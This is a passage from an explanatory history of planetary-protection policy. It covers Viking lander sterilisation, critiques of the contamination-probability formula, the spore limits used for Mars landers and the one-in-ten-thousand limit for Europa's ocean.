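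The number of spores on a Viking lander is usually put at about 300,000 before the final heating and 30 after it, figures COSPAR later used as benchmarks. If all 300,000 had reached the Martian surface alive, NASA's growth probability would imply an average of 0.3 colonies, or about a one in four chance of contamination. Getting down to 100 organisms required a reduction of at least 3,000 times, or about three and a half tenfold reductions. Planners assumed the heating would achieve four, leaving 30 survivors. The risk is then 30 × 0.000001, or 3 in 100,000, a little under a third of the mission's share.

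In June 1975 staff at the Kennedy Space Center sealed each lander in its cover and heated it in a chamber. They also blew hot nitrogen through the inside, because heating only the outside would have kept the outer parts at high temperature for far too long while the middle warmed up. The rule was 30 hours at 111.7°C, counted from when the coldest contaminated point reached that temperature. Including warming and cooling, one lander spent more than 43 hours in the chamber and the other almost 50.

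The figure of 30 survivors comes from dividing 300,000 by an assumed 10,000-fold reduction. Nobody counted the survivors, because the cover had to stay shut until the spacecraft had left the atmosphere, and opening it earlier would have meant heating the whole lander again.

Laboratory results allow a rough check of that assumption. In an example from Meltzer, half an hour at 125°C kills as many microbes as five hours at 104°C. By interpolation, heating at 111.7°C must last about 4.3 times as long as at 125°C to kill as many. Spores on bare metal need 10 to 30 minutes at 125°C for each tenfold reduction, so 30 hours at 111.7°C would produce at least 14 such reductions. Spores sealed in plastic need 210 to 300 minutes, so the same heating would produce only one or two. Assuming four tenfold reductions is therefore very cautious for the outside of the lander and too optimistic for microbes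 buried in its materials, although those had been through earlier heating.

Buried microbes are also the least likely to get out. Schalkowsky and colleagues calculated how much of a solid object a crash would have to break up to release them. A microbe escapes only if it lies within about a thousandth of a millimetre of a freshly broken surface. A one-foot cube that shatters into 260,000 pieces exposes about 1,200 square metres of surface per cubic metre of material. Multiplying this figure by the depth gives a release of about 0.12 percent of the microbes inside. The researchers expected results like this to justify milder heating than engineers had thought necessary.

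The strictest probability limit on Viking was for its life-detection experiments, which the biology team wanted to have less than a one in a million chance of being contaminated. To meet this limit, the manufacturer heated the biology package separately for 54 hours at 120°C before it went into the lander. The instruments detected no contamination after landing, before they received any Martian soil. This is some evidence that the heating worked in the biology package, but it doesn't test the estimate for the rest of the lander.

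### What the heating cost

The Viking programme cost $1.06 billion, according to The Planetary Society's *The Cost of NASA's Viking missions*. In 1972 the Bionetics Corporation won a $1 million contract to manage its quarantine and its microbiology laboratory. Much of the expense of sterilisation came from finding or designing parts that would survive the heat, which is hard to separate from the ordinary cost of building a lander. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory oversaw tests of more than 40,000 parts of 262 types. Engineers designed a new tape recorder with metal tape and dry lubricants, and chose nickel-cadmium batteries because the lighter silver-zinc ones leaked after heating.

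Sterilising the landers with heat also put their scientific instruments at risk. Each lander carried a gas chromatograph mass spectrometer, which heated soil and identified the compounds that came off, as a check on the biology experiments. The first lander's instrument developed a vacuum leak during the final heating. NASA calculated that the leak was tolerable and left the instrument in place, because replacing it would have meant sterilising the whole lander again, perhaps too late for the launch window. The second lander's instrument eventually failed on Mars after an electrical discharge. The instrument's technical manager, Dale Rushneck, suspected that heat had weakened the insulation around the connectors, but nobody proved it.

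The biology team also had to leave out glucose, which most known organisms can use as food, and an experiment that relied on an enzyme, because neither would have survived the heating. But the search for heat-resistant parts produced unusually robust spacecraft, and both landers lasted well. Steg and Cornell had treated delay as the main drawback of sterilisation, but on Viking sterilisation also limited which experiments could go.

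### Microbes that share one planet

On 30 January 1973, while NASA was preparing Viking, Michael Harrison and Warner North of the Stanford Research Institute in California told a NASA seminar in New Orleans that the standard formula had a structural fault. They objected to multiplying the expected number of released organisms by the probability of growth, but did not dispute any of the numbers that went into the formula.

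That multiplication is a good approximation if the organisms' fates are independent and few enough of them escape. Independence means that learning the first nine organisms had died would not change an expert's estimate for the tenth. Harrison and North thought this assumption unreasonable. A single microbe's fate is uncertain mainly because nobody knows enough about Mars, and that uncertainty applies to all the microbes at once. If nine die, Mars is probably hostile, so the tenth is more likely to die too.

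Their comparison was a thumbtack dropped onto a flat surface, where it can land in one of two positions, "heads" or "tails". Suppose three people each judge the chance of heads on one drop to be a half. They can still disagree about the chance of ten heads in a row:

- The first has dropped this tack for months and knows that it lands heads half the time. For this person the drops are independent, and the chance of ten heads is one in 1,024.
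- The second has heard that the tack always lands the same way, but not which way. For this person the chance of ten heads is still a half.
- The third has no idea how often it lands heads and considers every long-run frequency from 0 to 1 equally likely. For this person the chance is one in 11, or about 9 percent.

If φ is the unknown long-run share of heads, the chance of n heads in a row is the average of φⁿ, weighted by a person's beliefs about φ. The probability of heads on one drop is not enough to determine that chance. Similarly, an expert who puts the growth probability of one microbe at 1 in 10,000 has not yet given the probability that at least one of a thousand microbes would grow.

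Harrison and North drew three curves showing how the risk of contaminating Mars depends on the number of microbes released after a successful landing at the equator. All three start at 1 in 10,000 for a single microbe. If each microbe's chance of growing is independent of the others', the risk rises with the number released. If their chances are totally dependent, either all of them grow or all of them die, so the risk stays at 1 in 10,000 however many are released. The intermediate curve rises at first and levels off at 1 in 100, which represents the chance that microbes from Earth can contaminate Mars at all.

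A simple model reproduces the intermediate case. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that Mars can support microbes from Earth and that, if it can, each released microbe has an independent 1 in 100 chance of growing. The probability that a single released microbe grows is then 1 in 10,000, and the probability that at least one of k microbes grows is 0.01 × (1 − 0.99ᵏ).

| Organisms released | Independence | Intermediate case | Total dependence |
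|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent chance of one | 0.00003 | 0.00003 | 0.00003 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 30 | 0.0030 | 0.0026 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.0063 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
| 300,000 | almost 1 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |

Harrison and North used illustrative numbers and had no data to show which curve was right. They thought the state of knowledge in 1973 lay somewhere between the extremes.

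The formula's second independence assumption is that the growth probability is the same whether a lander releases ten organisms or a thousand. But a release of a thousand suggests that the lander crashed, and a lander that crashed may also have come down far from its target, perhaps near a pole, where liquid water seemed most likely.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 99 landings in 100 are soft landings at the equator that release one organism with a one in a million chance of growing. The other is a crash near a pole that releases 1,000 organisms, each with an independent one in a thousand chance of growing. The average release is about 11 organisms, and the growth probability averaged over landings is about 11 in a million, so the formula gives a risk of 1.2 in 10,000. If we instead calculate the risk for each kind of landing, weight it by how often that kind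 happens, and add the results, we get about 6 in 1,000, about 50 times as much.

The formula exaggerates the risk if microbes share the same fate, because the chance that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances. It can also understate the risk, if large releases tend to happen in hospitable places. Horowitz and his colleagues might have welcomed the first correction, but the second supports the emphasis Sagan's group placed on crashes and wet places.

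### What dependence does to sterilisation and to shares

In the table, cutting a release from 300,000 organisms to 30 reduces the risk of contamination from near certainty to 3 in 1,000 under independence. In the intermediate case, it reduces the risk only from 10 in 1,000 to 2.6 in 1,000. Under total dependence, the risk is the same for 30 organisms as for 300,000.

Cutting the release further, from 30 organisms to a 30 percent chance of a single one, reduces the risk about a hundredfold under independence, nearly ninetyfold in the intermediate case and about threefold under total dependence. If Mars is the main unknown, the most valuable heating is therefore the last part, which makes it likely that nothing alive gets out. An engineer who can't get close to that point has less reason to accept damage to the instruments for a partial reduction. Once the expected release is well below one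 organism, it hardly matters whether the microbes are independent, provided they would not escape in large groups.

Dependence between missions raises a similar problem for COSPAR's total. Suppose ten missions each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of contaminating Mars. If there is a 1 percent chance that Mars is hospitable, and each mission has a 1 percent chance of releasing enough microbes to contaminate a hospitable planet, the ten missions together have a risk of 9.6 in 10,000, almost the sum of their individual risks. But if every mission is certain to release enough microbes, and the chance that Mars is hospitable is 1 in 10,000, ten missions carry no more risk than one, because if the first doesn't contaminate Mars, the others won't either.

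An allocation stated as a single probability treats these cases as identical. Adding up the shares is still safe, because the sum can't be smaller than the true total. But it may use up a country's allowance on flights that add almost no risk, since the risk a flight adds depends on earlier flights. In the intermediate case, the first hundred microbes add a risk of 0.0063 and the second hundred add only 0.0023. Counting 0.0063 for each hundred gives a total of 0.0126, which is more than the chance that Mars can be contaminated at all.

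More seriously, dividing a limit among many missions doesn't protect against an error they all share, and every mission uses the same guess about Mars. Suppose ten missions each meet a limit of 1 in 10,000 by assuming a growth probability of one in a million, and better evidence then shows that the probability should have been 1 in 10,000. Each mission's actual risk was about 1 in 100, and the total risk is close to 10 percent even if the missions are otherwise independent.

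### Judging one chance in ten thousand

Harrison and North also doubted that experts could supply the number that the formula requires. Someone who puts one event at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in a million surely thinks that both are unlikely and that the second is less likely, but they advised against reading much more into the figures. The chance of being dealt a royal flush in five-card poker is about 1.5 in a million. A person who puts an event at 1 in a million should therefore prefer betting on the royal flush to betting on the event, but Harrison and North were not confident that the person would choose that way if offered the bet.

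Harrison and North attributed the difficulty of judging very small probabilities to a lack of familiar events to compare them with. Below about 1 in 100, people have trouble thinking of anything that seems equally likely, and in many applications 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 serves as "a working definition of impossibility." Scientists often handle small numbers, but Harrison and North doubted that scientists were used to judging the strength of their own beliefs on that scale.

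One way to help experts judge very small probabilities is to give them reference events, such as poker hands. Harrison and North preferred to break the event into steps, each likely enough for a person to judge, and to ask for the probability of each step given the ones before it. They proposed modelling the landing first, then the number of microbes released in each type of landing, and then the chance of contamination given both. The last step could account for facts about Mars, such as whether liquid water exists near the landing site.

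Breaking the problem up also lets microbiologists judge how heat affects spores while planetary scientists judge the chance of finding water. Experts who disagree about growth can find out whether they disagree about water, radiation or nutrients, and may be able to settle the matter by sharing information. But this approach requires more judgments, each of which can be wrong, and Chamberlain's worry about overlooked failures still applies. A person who judges four steps at one in ten each gets a probability of 1 in 10,000 without having to imagine a chance that small, but the answer is still too low if microbes have a second route to the same result that nobody has thought of.

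Harrison and North then asked what COSPAR's limit meant. If COSPAR only wanted the product in the formula to stay below a fixed number, engineers could comply by continuing to use the formula. The product would then be an index of the threat, with no special significance beyond countries' agreement on it. If COSPAR wanted to limit the probability of contamination, the calculation had to reflect what scientists believed about Mars, including how one microbe's fate bears on another's. Levinthal and colleagues had wanted NASA to weigh the probability of contamination against the mission's value and the harm contamination would do, which is possible only with a real probability.

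### The Stanford estimate for Viking

NASA then had the Stanford Research Institute assess the Viking landers. North, Judd and Pezier prepared the results, *Methodology for Assessing the Probability of Contaminating Mars*, for a COSPAR meeting in São Paulo in June 1974, a year before the launches. They replaced the single growth probability with a four-part model.

The first part estimates how many microbes of each type remain at different places on the lander when it arrives. The second covers whether the landing is hard or soft and how microbes get off the lander. They can be pushed directly into the soil, worn off by dust storms, or shaken loose by vibration and similar effects. The third follows the released microbes through the Martian environment with a Markov process, a model in which a microbe moves between states, such as drifting or dead, with fixed probabilities that depend only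 on its present state. The fourth estimates how many of the microbes that reach usable water can reproduce. To do so, a microbe must tolerate a lack of oxygen, grow at around 0°C or below, and find nutrients.

The way a microbe leaves the lander makes a large difference to its chances:

| Way of leaving the lander | Probability of growth |
|---|---|
| Pushed into the soil | 28 in a million |
| Shaken loose | 5.3 in a million |
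| Worn off by dust storms | 0.28 in a million |

Microbes pushed into the soil are shielded from the ultraviolet light that would kill exposed ones within minutes, while those worn off by the wind have to survive a dust storm. NASA's single figure of one in a million lies inside this range, but if the model is right, it is 28 times too low for microbes pushed into the soil.

The overall estimate was 6 in a million for each lander, about a sixteenth of the limit of 1 in 10,000. North and colleagues based it on expert judgment and said it needed further scientific review. They recommended that NASA stop using a single growth probability for all organisms to set sterilisation requirements.

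North and colleagues' model dealt with only part of the 1973 criticism, although North had helped to write both papers. It distinguishes hard from soft landings and one way of escaping from another, but it leaves out the landing site, one of Harrison and North's main examples. The model's four parts also work in expected numbers of microbes, and the final result is the expected number that reproduce. North and colleagues treated this as the probability of contamination because it was far below one. Strictly, it is an upper limit on that probability, so this error, at least, would make the estimate too cautious. An expected number of 6 in a million could mean a 6 in a million chance that one microbe reproduces, or a 6 in 100 million chance that a hundred do. One would expect the second if the microbes' fates depended heavily on conditions on Mars.

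North and colleagues also estimated how far new information might change their result. They treated 16 of the inputs as uncertain and assigned probabilities to higher and lower values. The most important uncertainties were whether microbes could reach water, whether they would survive the journey, and whether they could then tolerate the conditions and find food. They put the chance that further research would bring the estimate below one in a million at 50 percent, and the chance that it would raise the estimate above NASA's limit at "a few percent".

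If 6 in a million is the average over the possible revisions, and "a few percent" means 3 percent, then the cases above 1 in 10,000 contribute at least 3 in a million to that average. At least half of the estimated risk would then come from the small chance that the experts had seriously misjudged Mars.

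## Spore counts for Mars landers in place of a calculated probability

North and his colleagues had found that their estimate for Viking depended most on whether microbes could reach water on Mars and survive there. The landers supplied the first direct evidence in 1976. It convinced experts that growth was much less likely than NASA had assumed, but gave them no good way to estimate how unlikely. In 1982 NASA moved away from calculating the probability of contamination, and most Mars landers since then have had to meet a limit on bacterial spores.

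### From near certainty to one in ten billion

The growth estimates in this table cover about the same ten orders of magnitude as the National Research Council's chart for 1964 to 1978.

| Date | Source | Chance that one released microbe grows |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1960s | Jaffe | Close to 1 |
| 1965 | Sagan and Coleman | 1 in 100 |
| 1969 | Schalkowsky and colleagues | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1970 | Study for the Space Science Board | 3 in a billion |
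| After 1970 | NASA, for Viking | 1 in a million |
| 1974 | North and colleagues | 0.28 to 28 in a million |
| 1978 | National Research Council | Below 1 in 10 billion for most of the surface |

The estimate fell from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in a billion before any spacecraft had landed on Mars. The 1970 study also gave a chance of less than one in a thousand that the true value exceeded 1 in 10,000. If that chance was close to one in a thousand, those cases alone would raise the average to about 1 in 10 million, more than 30 times the best estimate of 3 in a billion. NASA's choice of one in a million was therefore less excessive than it looks beside that estimate.

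The Viking landers found strong oxidants, which destroy organic matter, in the soil at both landing sites, and no organic compounds, even at a few parts per billion. The National Research Council's *Recommendations on Quarantine Policy for Mars, Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus, Neptune, and Titan* (1978) concluded that no organism from Earth could grow within a few centimetres of the surface anywhere between the polar caps. But the landers had sampled only a few square metres, so the Council's committee couldn't rule out an oasis elsewhere. The committee thought an oasis extremely unlikely, but knew of "no quantitative basis" for assigning it a probability.

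They had to produce one anyway, because COSPAR's rules still limited the probability of contamination and nobody could calculate it without a growth value. They recommended three upper limits, for quarantine calculations only:

- 1 in 10 billion for the top 6 centimetres of soil between the polar caps
- 1 in 100 million for deeper soil in the same regions
- 1 in 10 million for the polar caps

Deeper soil might be free of oxidants, but it is very cold. The committee estimated that the highest temperature 24 centimetres down was about −50°C in the north and −35°C in the south, while the coldest confirmed growth of any organism on Earth was at −15°C. The committee still set a higher value than for the surface, because the orbiters could have missed warm patches less than 2 kilometres across, and because a thin layer of soil might be both warm and deep enough to be free of oxidants. The polar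 caps have ice, and scientists knew less about conditions there.

The surface value is the product of six estimates. The committee put the chance of suitable liquid water below 1 in 100, the chance of surviving repeated freezing below 1 in 10, and the chance of avoiding lethal ultraviolet light below 1 in 10. It put the chance of finding the right organic compounds well below 1 in 100 and the chance that there were no powerful oxidants well below 1 in 1,000. It put the chance that the microbe could live without oxygen at 1 in 10.

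Multiplying these figures is valid only if each one takes the others into account. The committee treated the lack of organic compounds as evidence of how powerful the oxidants were, so a place without oxidants would be more likely than average to contain organic compounds. If such a place were certain to contain them, the product would be 1 in 100 million, a hundred times higher. Harrison and North had warned about this kind of dependence five years earlier, though between microbes.

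Based on the new values, the committee judged that NASA could lower the unsterilised Viking orbiters to within 300 kilometres of Mars, and that future craft making a soft landing between the polar caps would not need a final heating. It did not object to heating that cost nothing and harmed no instruments, but it opposed giving up an experiment for unnecessary sterilisation.

### Categories instead of a guiding probability

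After 1978 NASA looked for ways to simplify the rules and rely less on mathematical models. According to the National Academies, it adopted a qualitative policy in 1982 and proposed it to COSPAR, which in 1984 replaced its guiding criterion, a probability of one in a thousand, with five categories of mission. Category I covers places of no direct interest for the origin of life, such as Mercury, and has no requirements. Category II covers places of interest where contamination has only a remote chance of spoiling later research. Flybys and orbiters of Mars fall into Category III, landers into Category IV, and missions that return to Earth into Category V.

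A mission belongs in Category III or IV if scientific opinion holds that there is a "significant" chance of contamination that could compromise later investigations. COSPAR's 2020 policy, quoted in the National Academies' *Evaluation of Bioburden Requirements for Mars Missions* (2021), defines "significant" without a number, as the presence of places where organisms from Earth could survive and replicate, and "some likelihood" that they would get there by a plausible route. Experts can agree that a mission meets this definition even if they disagree about whether the chance of growth is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 billion.

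The rules kept probabilities for events that engineers know how to model. NASA still requires an orbiter to have less than a 1 percent chance of hitting Mars in its first 20 years, and less than a 5 percent chance in the following 30. An orbiter that can't meet these limits must carry fewer than 500,000 spores. The 1964 limit on accidental impact was 3 in 100,000, less than 1/300 of the 1 percent limit, though it covered only about ten years.

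In 1992 a task group recommended that NASA stop calculating the probability of contamination for Mars. According to the National Academies' *Assessment of the 1978 Report*, the group judged that the potential for contamination was "difficult if not impossible" to estimate and that further attempts to put a value on growth would be "purely subjective". *Planetary protection issues for the MESUR mission* (Klein, 1993) reports that specialists at a workshop on a planned set of small Mars landers agreed almost unanimously that the 1978 values were either right or too high. The task group accepted this, so its recommendation did not come from a fear that the values were too low.

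The group worked through an example to show how little use the method was. It gave a microbe a 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 chance of surviving the trip, and a 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 chance of getting off the lander. With the 1978 value for growth on the Martian surface, each microbe aboard has about a 1 in 100 trillion chance of contaminating Mars. A limit of 1 in 1,000 would allow 100 billion microbes, or 100,000 on every square centimetre of a spacecraft with 100 square metres of surface.

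The example allotted the whole planet's limit to a single mission. A mission limit of 1 in 10,000 would still allow 10 billion microbes, about 30,000 times the number of spores on a Viking lander before heating. Few biologists would want to look for life with such a dirty spacecraft, even though the calculation isn't wrong. The result also depends on a growth value that the 1978 committee supplied against its better judgement.

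By this time the main reason for cleaning landers had changed. The task group thought that organisms from Earth had almost no chance of multiplying on the Martian surface. It was more worried that scientists using new instruments that could detect single cells would mistake contamination for Martian life. Dead cells and fragments of cells could cause the same mistake. The group therefore recommended that landers looking for living organisms be at least as sterile as Viking, and other landers at least as clean as Viking was before its final heating.

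### Limits taken from Viking

COSPAR turned these recommendations into numbers using Viking's figures, which the National Academies list. A lander that does not look for life may carry up to 300 spores per square metre and up to 300,000 on all its surfaces, the levels for Viking before heating. The two limits are equal for a lander with 1,000 square metres of surface, inside and out. If part of the spacecraft, such as a heat shield, will hit the ground, the whole spacecraft may carry up to 500,000 spores, including those inside solid materials. Planners assume that these buried spores stay in place during a soft landing.

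The limit for a sterilised lander is 30 spores on its surfaces, the level assumed for Viking after heating. Nobody counted the surviving spores on Viking, and missions still don't have to. They show that they have met the limit by applying an approved heat treatment to hardware that started with 300,000 spores.

Spores this sparse would be almost impossible to count. Thirty spores on 1,000 square metres is 0.03 per square metre, so technicians would have to swab about 33 square metres to expect to find one. That would take about 13,000 swabs of four square inches each, the size used on Viking.

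Like the figure of one in ten thousand that NASA adopted in 1962, these limits reflect what engineers could achieve at the time. None of them came from an estimate of the risk to Mars. Their advantage is that a real mission had met them.

### What the limits imply about risk

A spore limit still involves an assumption about growth. If officials allow 300,000 spores and also want the chance of contamination to stay below some figure, they are assuming that each spore's chance of growing is low enough to meet it. The table shows the two surface limits multiplied by the 1978 growth values. The calculation assumes that every spore reaches Mars alive and comes off the lander in the region named, and that the spores counted are the only organisms that matter. It also treats the 1978 upper limits as the actual values.

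| Region | Chance of growth for one spore | Risk with 300,000 spores | Risk with 30 spores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 6 cm between the polar caps | 1 in 10 billion | 3 in 100,000 | 3 in a billion |
| Deeper soil between the polar caps | 1 in 100 million | 3 in 1,000 | 3 in 10 million |
| Polar caps | 1 in 10 million | 3 in 100 | 3 in a million |

If the limit for one mission is 1 in 10,000, the final share for each Viking lander, an unheated lander meets it on the ordinary surface, where its risk is a little under a third of the limit. Its risk is 30 times the limit if it releases its spores into deeper soil, and 300 times the limit at the polar caps. A lander with 30 spores meets the limit everywhere, with a risk of at most 1/33 of the limit.

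These results depend heavily on the assumptions. With the 1992 task group's figures for survival and release, every risk in the table would fall by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000, and an unheated lander would meet the limit even at the polar caps. But if there were 100 living organisms for every spore counted, all equally able to grow on Mars, the unheated lander would exceed the limit even on the ordinary surface. That case is very pessimistic, because most of those organisms would probably be less hardy than spores.

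In 2002 COSPAR extended the stricter limit to landers that enter "special regions", where organisms from Earth are likely to propagate or Martian life may well exist. The 1978 values may be far too low for such places. If each spore had an independent 1 in 100 chance of growing in a damp spot on Mars, a lander that released 30 live spores there would have about a 1 in 4 chance of contaminating it. That chance would stay below 1 in 10,000 only if each spore's chance of growing were below about 3 in a million, which would be oddly low for a region defined by its suitability for life.

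### What the spore test counts

In the standard test, technicians wipe a small area of hardware and heat the sample to 80°C for 15 minutes. The heat kills most active cells but not heat-resistant spores. The technicians then put the sample on a nutrient gel at 32°C and count the colonies that appear within 72 hours. They estimate the total by scaling this count up to the whole surface.

The test misses microbes that die in the heat, grow too slowly, need food the test doesn't provide, or can't grow in air. But the 1978 committee assumed that a microbe would have to live without oxygen and cope with severe cold to grow on Mars. Some of the bacteria that form colonies in the test can also live without oxygen, but the test doesn't show which ones. It also doesn't detect the dead cells that worried the 1992 task group, and sterilising a lander with heat doesn't remove them.

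Swabs can't reach microbes buried in paint, glue or plastic, so missions use assigned values for these. In 2006 the National Academies noted that the values came from data older than Viking and might not suit modern materials. The Academies also wanted NASA to replace spore counts with molecular tests for all missions launched from 2016. One test measures ATP, a molecule that living cells use to store energy. Others identify species by their genes, which could show whether a lander carries any that might tolerate Martian conditions. NASA's present standard allows missions to propose genetic methods but still includes the spore test.

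A crude test is worth keeping if everyone performs it in the same way. Engineers can compare a new rover's spore count with Viking's even if both are too low by an unknown factor, and they can use a high count to identify which part to clean again. Most importantly, managers can't turn a failed spore test into a pass by choosing a lower growth value. They could do that with a calculated probability, since the 1978 values differ by a factor of a thousand from one region to another and experts could defend an even wider range.

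Using a spore count in place of a calculated probability works only if people treat the count as a measure of cleanliness, which is how NASA describes it. Two landers with the same number of spores may carry very different microbes, and a lander with half as many spores does not necessarily pose half the risk to Mars.

### When most swabs are blank

At the limit of 300 spores per square metre, a swab of four square inches would pick up 0.8 of a spore on average, so nearly half the swabs would grow nothing. On cleaner hardware, almost all swabs are blank. Counting every blank as zero underestimates a spacecraft's contamination, but assigning each part the highest spore density compatible with its blanks and adding up the parts overestimates it.

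Bayesian statistics offers a compromise between the two. Engineers begin with a distribution of likely spore densities, based on similar hardware, and update it with the new counts. Suppose they give past experience the same weight as finding one spore on 0.05 square metres, or 20 per square metre. They then take 100 swabs covering 0.25 square metres, and nothing grows. In the standard model for such counts, the updated average is one spore on 0.3 square metres, or 3.3 per square metre, with a 95 percent chance that the true density is below 10 per square metre.

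If engineers have more confidence in past experience, and give it the same weight as finding ten spores on half a square metre, the starting density is still 20 spores per square metre, but the updated average is 13, four times as high as before. They therefore need a good reason for the weight they give to old data in a Bayesian estimate. But the method lets them add up the averages for hundreds of parts and say how uncertain the total is. It improves only the estimate of what is on the spacecraft, and can't correct for microbes that never grow in the dish or for ignorance about Mars.

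NASA's most recent rover, Perseverance, landed in 2021 as part of the Mars 2020 mission. *Planetary Protection Implementation and Verification Approach for the Mars 2020 Mission* reports that the cleaning campaign involved more than 16,000 biological samples and ended with a total of 373,000 spores, 25.4 percent below the limit of 500,000. Multiplying that total by the 1978 growth value for the surface gives a risk of about 4 in 100,000 if every spore survives and escapes. The 25.4 percent margin is useful for comparing the mission with its limit, but it is far smaller than the hundredfold uncertainty about how many microbes the test misses.

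### The present rules for Mars landers

NASA's *Implementing Planetary Protection Requirements for Space Flight* (2022) is the agency's current standard. It gives these limits for landers:

| Mission | Total spores | Spores on surfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lander | 500,000 | 300,000 |
| Looks for life or collects samples for return | 500,000 | 300,000, with 30 on the parts that handle samples |
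| Drives or drills into a special region | 500,000 | 300,000, with 30 on the parts that touch it |
| Lands in a special region | 500,000 | 30 |
| Could contaminate a special region if the landing goes wrong | 200,000 | 30 |

The total of 500,000 now applies to ordinary landers whether or not they have parts that will crash. COSPAR's 2026 policy has the same basic limits of 500,000 and 300,000. NASA's earlier rules, which the National Academies summarise, allowed a total of only 15,000 spores in the last case in the table, and applied that limit when the chance of accidentally landing in a special region was above 1 percent. The present total for that case is 13 times higher.

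NASA has also brought back a calculated probability as an alternative to the spore limits. A mission may submit a rigorous analysis showing that the chance of a "biological inoculation event" in a potentially habitable environment is below 1 in 10,000. Such an event occurs when a living organism reaches a place with the nutrients and conditions it needs to replicate. Engineers can account for microbes that die in space or on the Martian surface, and for how long wind or other processes would take to carry the rest to a habitable place. Independent reviewers examine each analysis. For a mission that looks for life, the analysis must instead show that contamination will not compromise the experiment.

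This calculation avoids a separate guess about growth, but it requires an estimate of how likely a microbe is to reach a habitable place, and few such places on Mars have been found or studied. The two options also differ in strictness. A lander with 30 live spores on its surfaces may set down in a special region under the spore limit. It would meet the probability limit only if each spore had less than about a 3 in a million chance of reaching a habitable place alive. Engineers might be able to show that for spores exposed to sunlight, but it would be difficult to show for spores on a drill that goes straight into damp ground.

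The National Academies reviewed the spore limits in 2021, after a NASA advisory board had questioned whether all of Mars needed the same protection. They found that looser limits could be appropriate for missions that stay on the surface, or that dig no deeper than about a metre where there is no sign of ice. Existing instruments can't reliably detect ice between 1 and 10 metres down. Such missions would have to stay some distance from caves and other openings, because wind could carry living microbes there. The Academies wanted some cleaning to continue in case a landing went wrong, but their findings included no new spore limit.

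They also criticised rules based only on how likely contamination is, and not on how much it would matter. *Risk Management and Post-Landing Approaches to Planetary Protection*, a chapter of the National Academies' review, suggested ranking both on five-point scales. A very clean lander on uninteresting ground would score one on each scale, and astronauts landing in a special region without precautions would score five on each. This would let planners account for the landing site and for microbes that die after arrival. But someone must still decide whether contamination is "remote" or "improbable", and different experts may use these words for very different probabilities.

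A mission's discoveries on Mars can also change the risk, and a spore limit applied before launch can't be adjusted to reflect them. In 2014 the team operating the Curiosity rover saw what looked like a recent flow of water, though they later interpreted it as a small sand avalanche. From 2016 they checked for such features every day, and when they found a possible special region, they stopped the rover's arm and other surface work until specialists had assessed it.

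Human missions make it harder to avoid the question of whether microbes could grow on Mars, because astronauts would bring far more of them than any spore limit allows. In June 2026 a National Academies committee held a meeting, *Limits of Terrestrial Life and the Probability of Growth on Mars*, to help NASA identify the factors it needs to model survival and growth there. In the National Academies' *Slido summary report*, Andrew Schuerger, one of the speakers, wrote that most bacteria and all fungi tested so far cannot grow under the combined low pressure, cold and lack of oxygen on Mars. Another participant, Brian Clement, asked whether any agency was funding tests that ran for months or years, instead of days, to see if microbes replicate under Martian conditions.

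## One in ten thousand for the oceans of Europa and other icy moons

Jupiter's moon Europa probably has a saltwater ocean under its ice. In 2000, long after NASA had moved away from calculating the probability of contamination for Mars, a National Research Council task group recommended calculating it for Europa. The group's report, *Recommended Planetary Protection Strategy for Europa*, called for each mission to have less than a one in ten thousand chance of contaminating the ocean with a living organism from Earth "at any time in the future".

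### Why Europa got a probability limit

The 1992 task group gave up on calculating a probability for Mars because nobody could estimate the chance of growth. The 2000 group knew even less about Europa, but most of its members favoured a calculated probability. They argued that sorting missions into categories requires detailed knowledge of the destination. They also thought that a single organism could colonise the whole of a global ocean under the surface, which could not happen on Mars.

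A limit on the probability of contamination also had a practical advantage over a limit on spores at launch, because it let designers account for microbes that would die during the mission. Jupiter's radiation belts kill microbes on any spacecraft that spends long enough near Europa.

Two minorities within the group wanted looser rules. One thought the Mars categories were enough, with extra tests for radiation-resistant microbes. The other argued that no place on Earth combines Europa's extremes of cold, pressure and chemistry, so no organism could have adapted to all of them, and the chance of growth was "indistinguishable from zero". The majority replied that too little was known about the limits of life, and put the chance of growth at one in a million.

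The only reason the group gave for choosing one in ten thousand was that COSPAR had used it in its 1964 resolution. In 2012 another committee of the National Academies noted that the historical literature contains no rationale for COSPAR's choice either. Smith and Hendrickson (2022), in *Protecting ocean worlds*, trace the limit to 1962 and to Jaffe. The limit for Europa's ocean therefore seems to originate from his estimate of how well engineers could sterilise a spacecraft.

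The number also now limited a different probability, that an organism would reach the ocean rather than that one would be aboard a lander. A spacecraft carrying millions of microbes can therefore comply if it is unlikely to hit the moon. The earlier use explains why the figure was familiar, but does little to justify it.

### The task group's sample calculation

The National Academies' *Calculating the Probability of Contamination, Pc* shows how a mission might comply by working through a longer version of the Sagan–Coleman formula for a spacecraft that ends up on Europa's surface. It assumes that every part of the spacecraft receives 7 megarads of radiation. Commercial sterilisation uses 1 to 5 megarads, according to Smith and Hendrickson.

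The task group divided microbes into four types by their resistance to radiation. Nearly all the calculated risk comes from rare, highly resistant cells such as *Deinococcus radiodurans*:

| Step | Value for the most resistant cells |
|---|---|
| Cells aboard that would grow in a laboratory dish | 150,000 |
| Living cells for each one that grows in a dish | 1,000 |
| Fraction left after sterilisation before launch | 1 (none assumed) |
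| Fraction that survives the flight | 0.5 |
| Fraction that survives 7 megarads | 0.00001 |
| Chance of landing at a geologically active site | 0.1 |
| Fraction buried under at least a metre of ice | 0.5 |
| Chance that a cell survives and multiplies in the ocean | 0.000001 |
| Product | 0.000038 |

The result, 3.8 in 100,000, is within the limit. At 6 megarads, a hundred times as many of these cells survive and the risk rises to 3.8 in 1,000, far above the limit. At 8 megarads, the total risk from all four types falls to about 1.3 in 10 million. A modest error in the dose, or in how well the cells tolerate it, can therefore change whether a mission complies.

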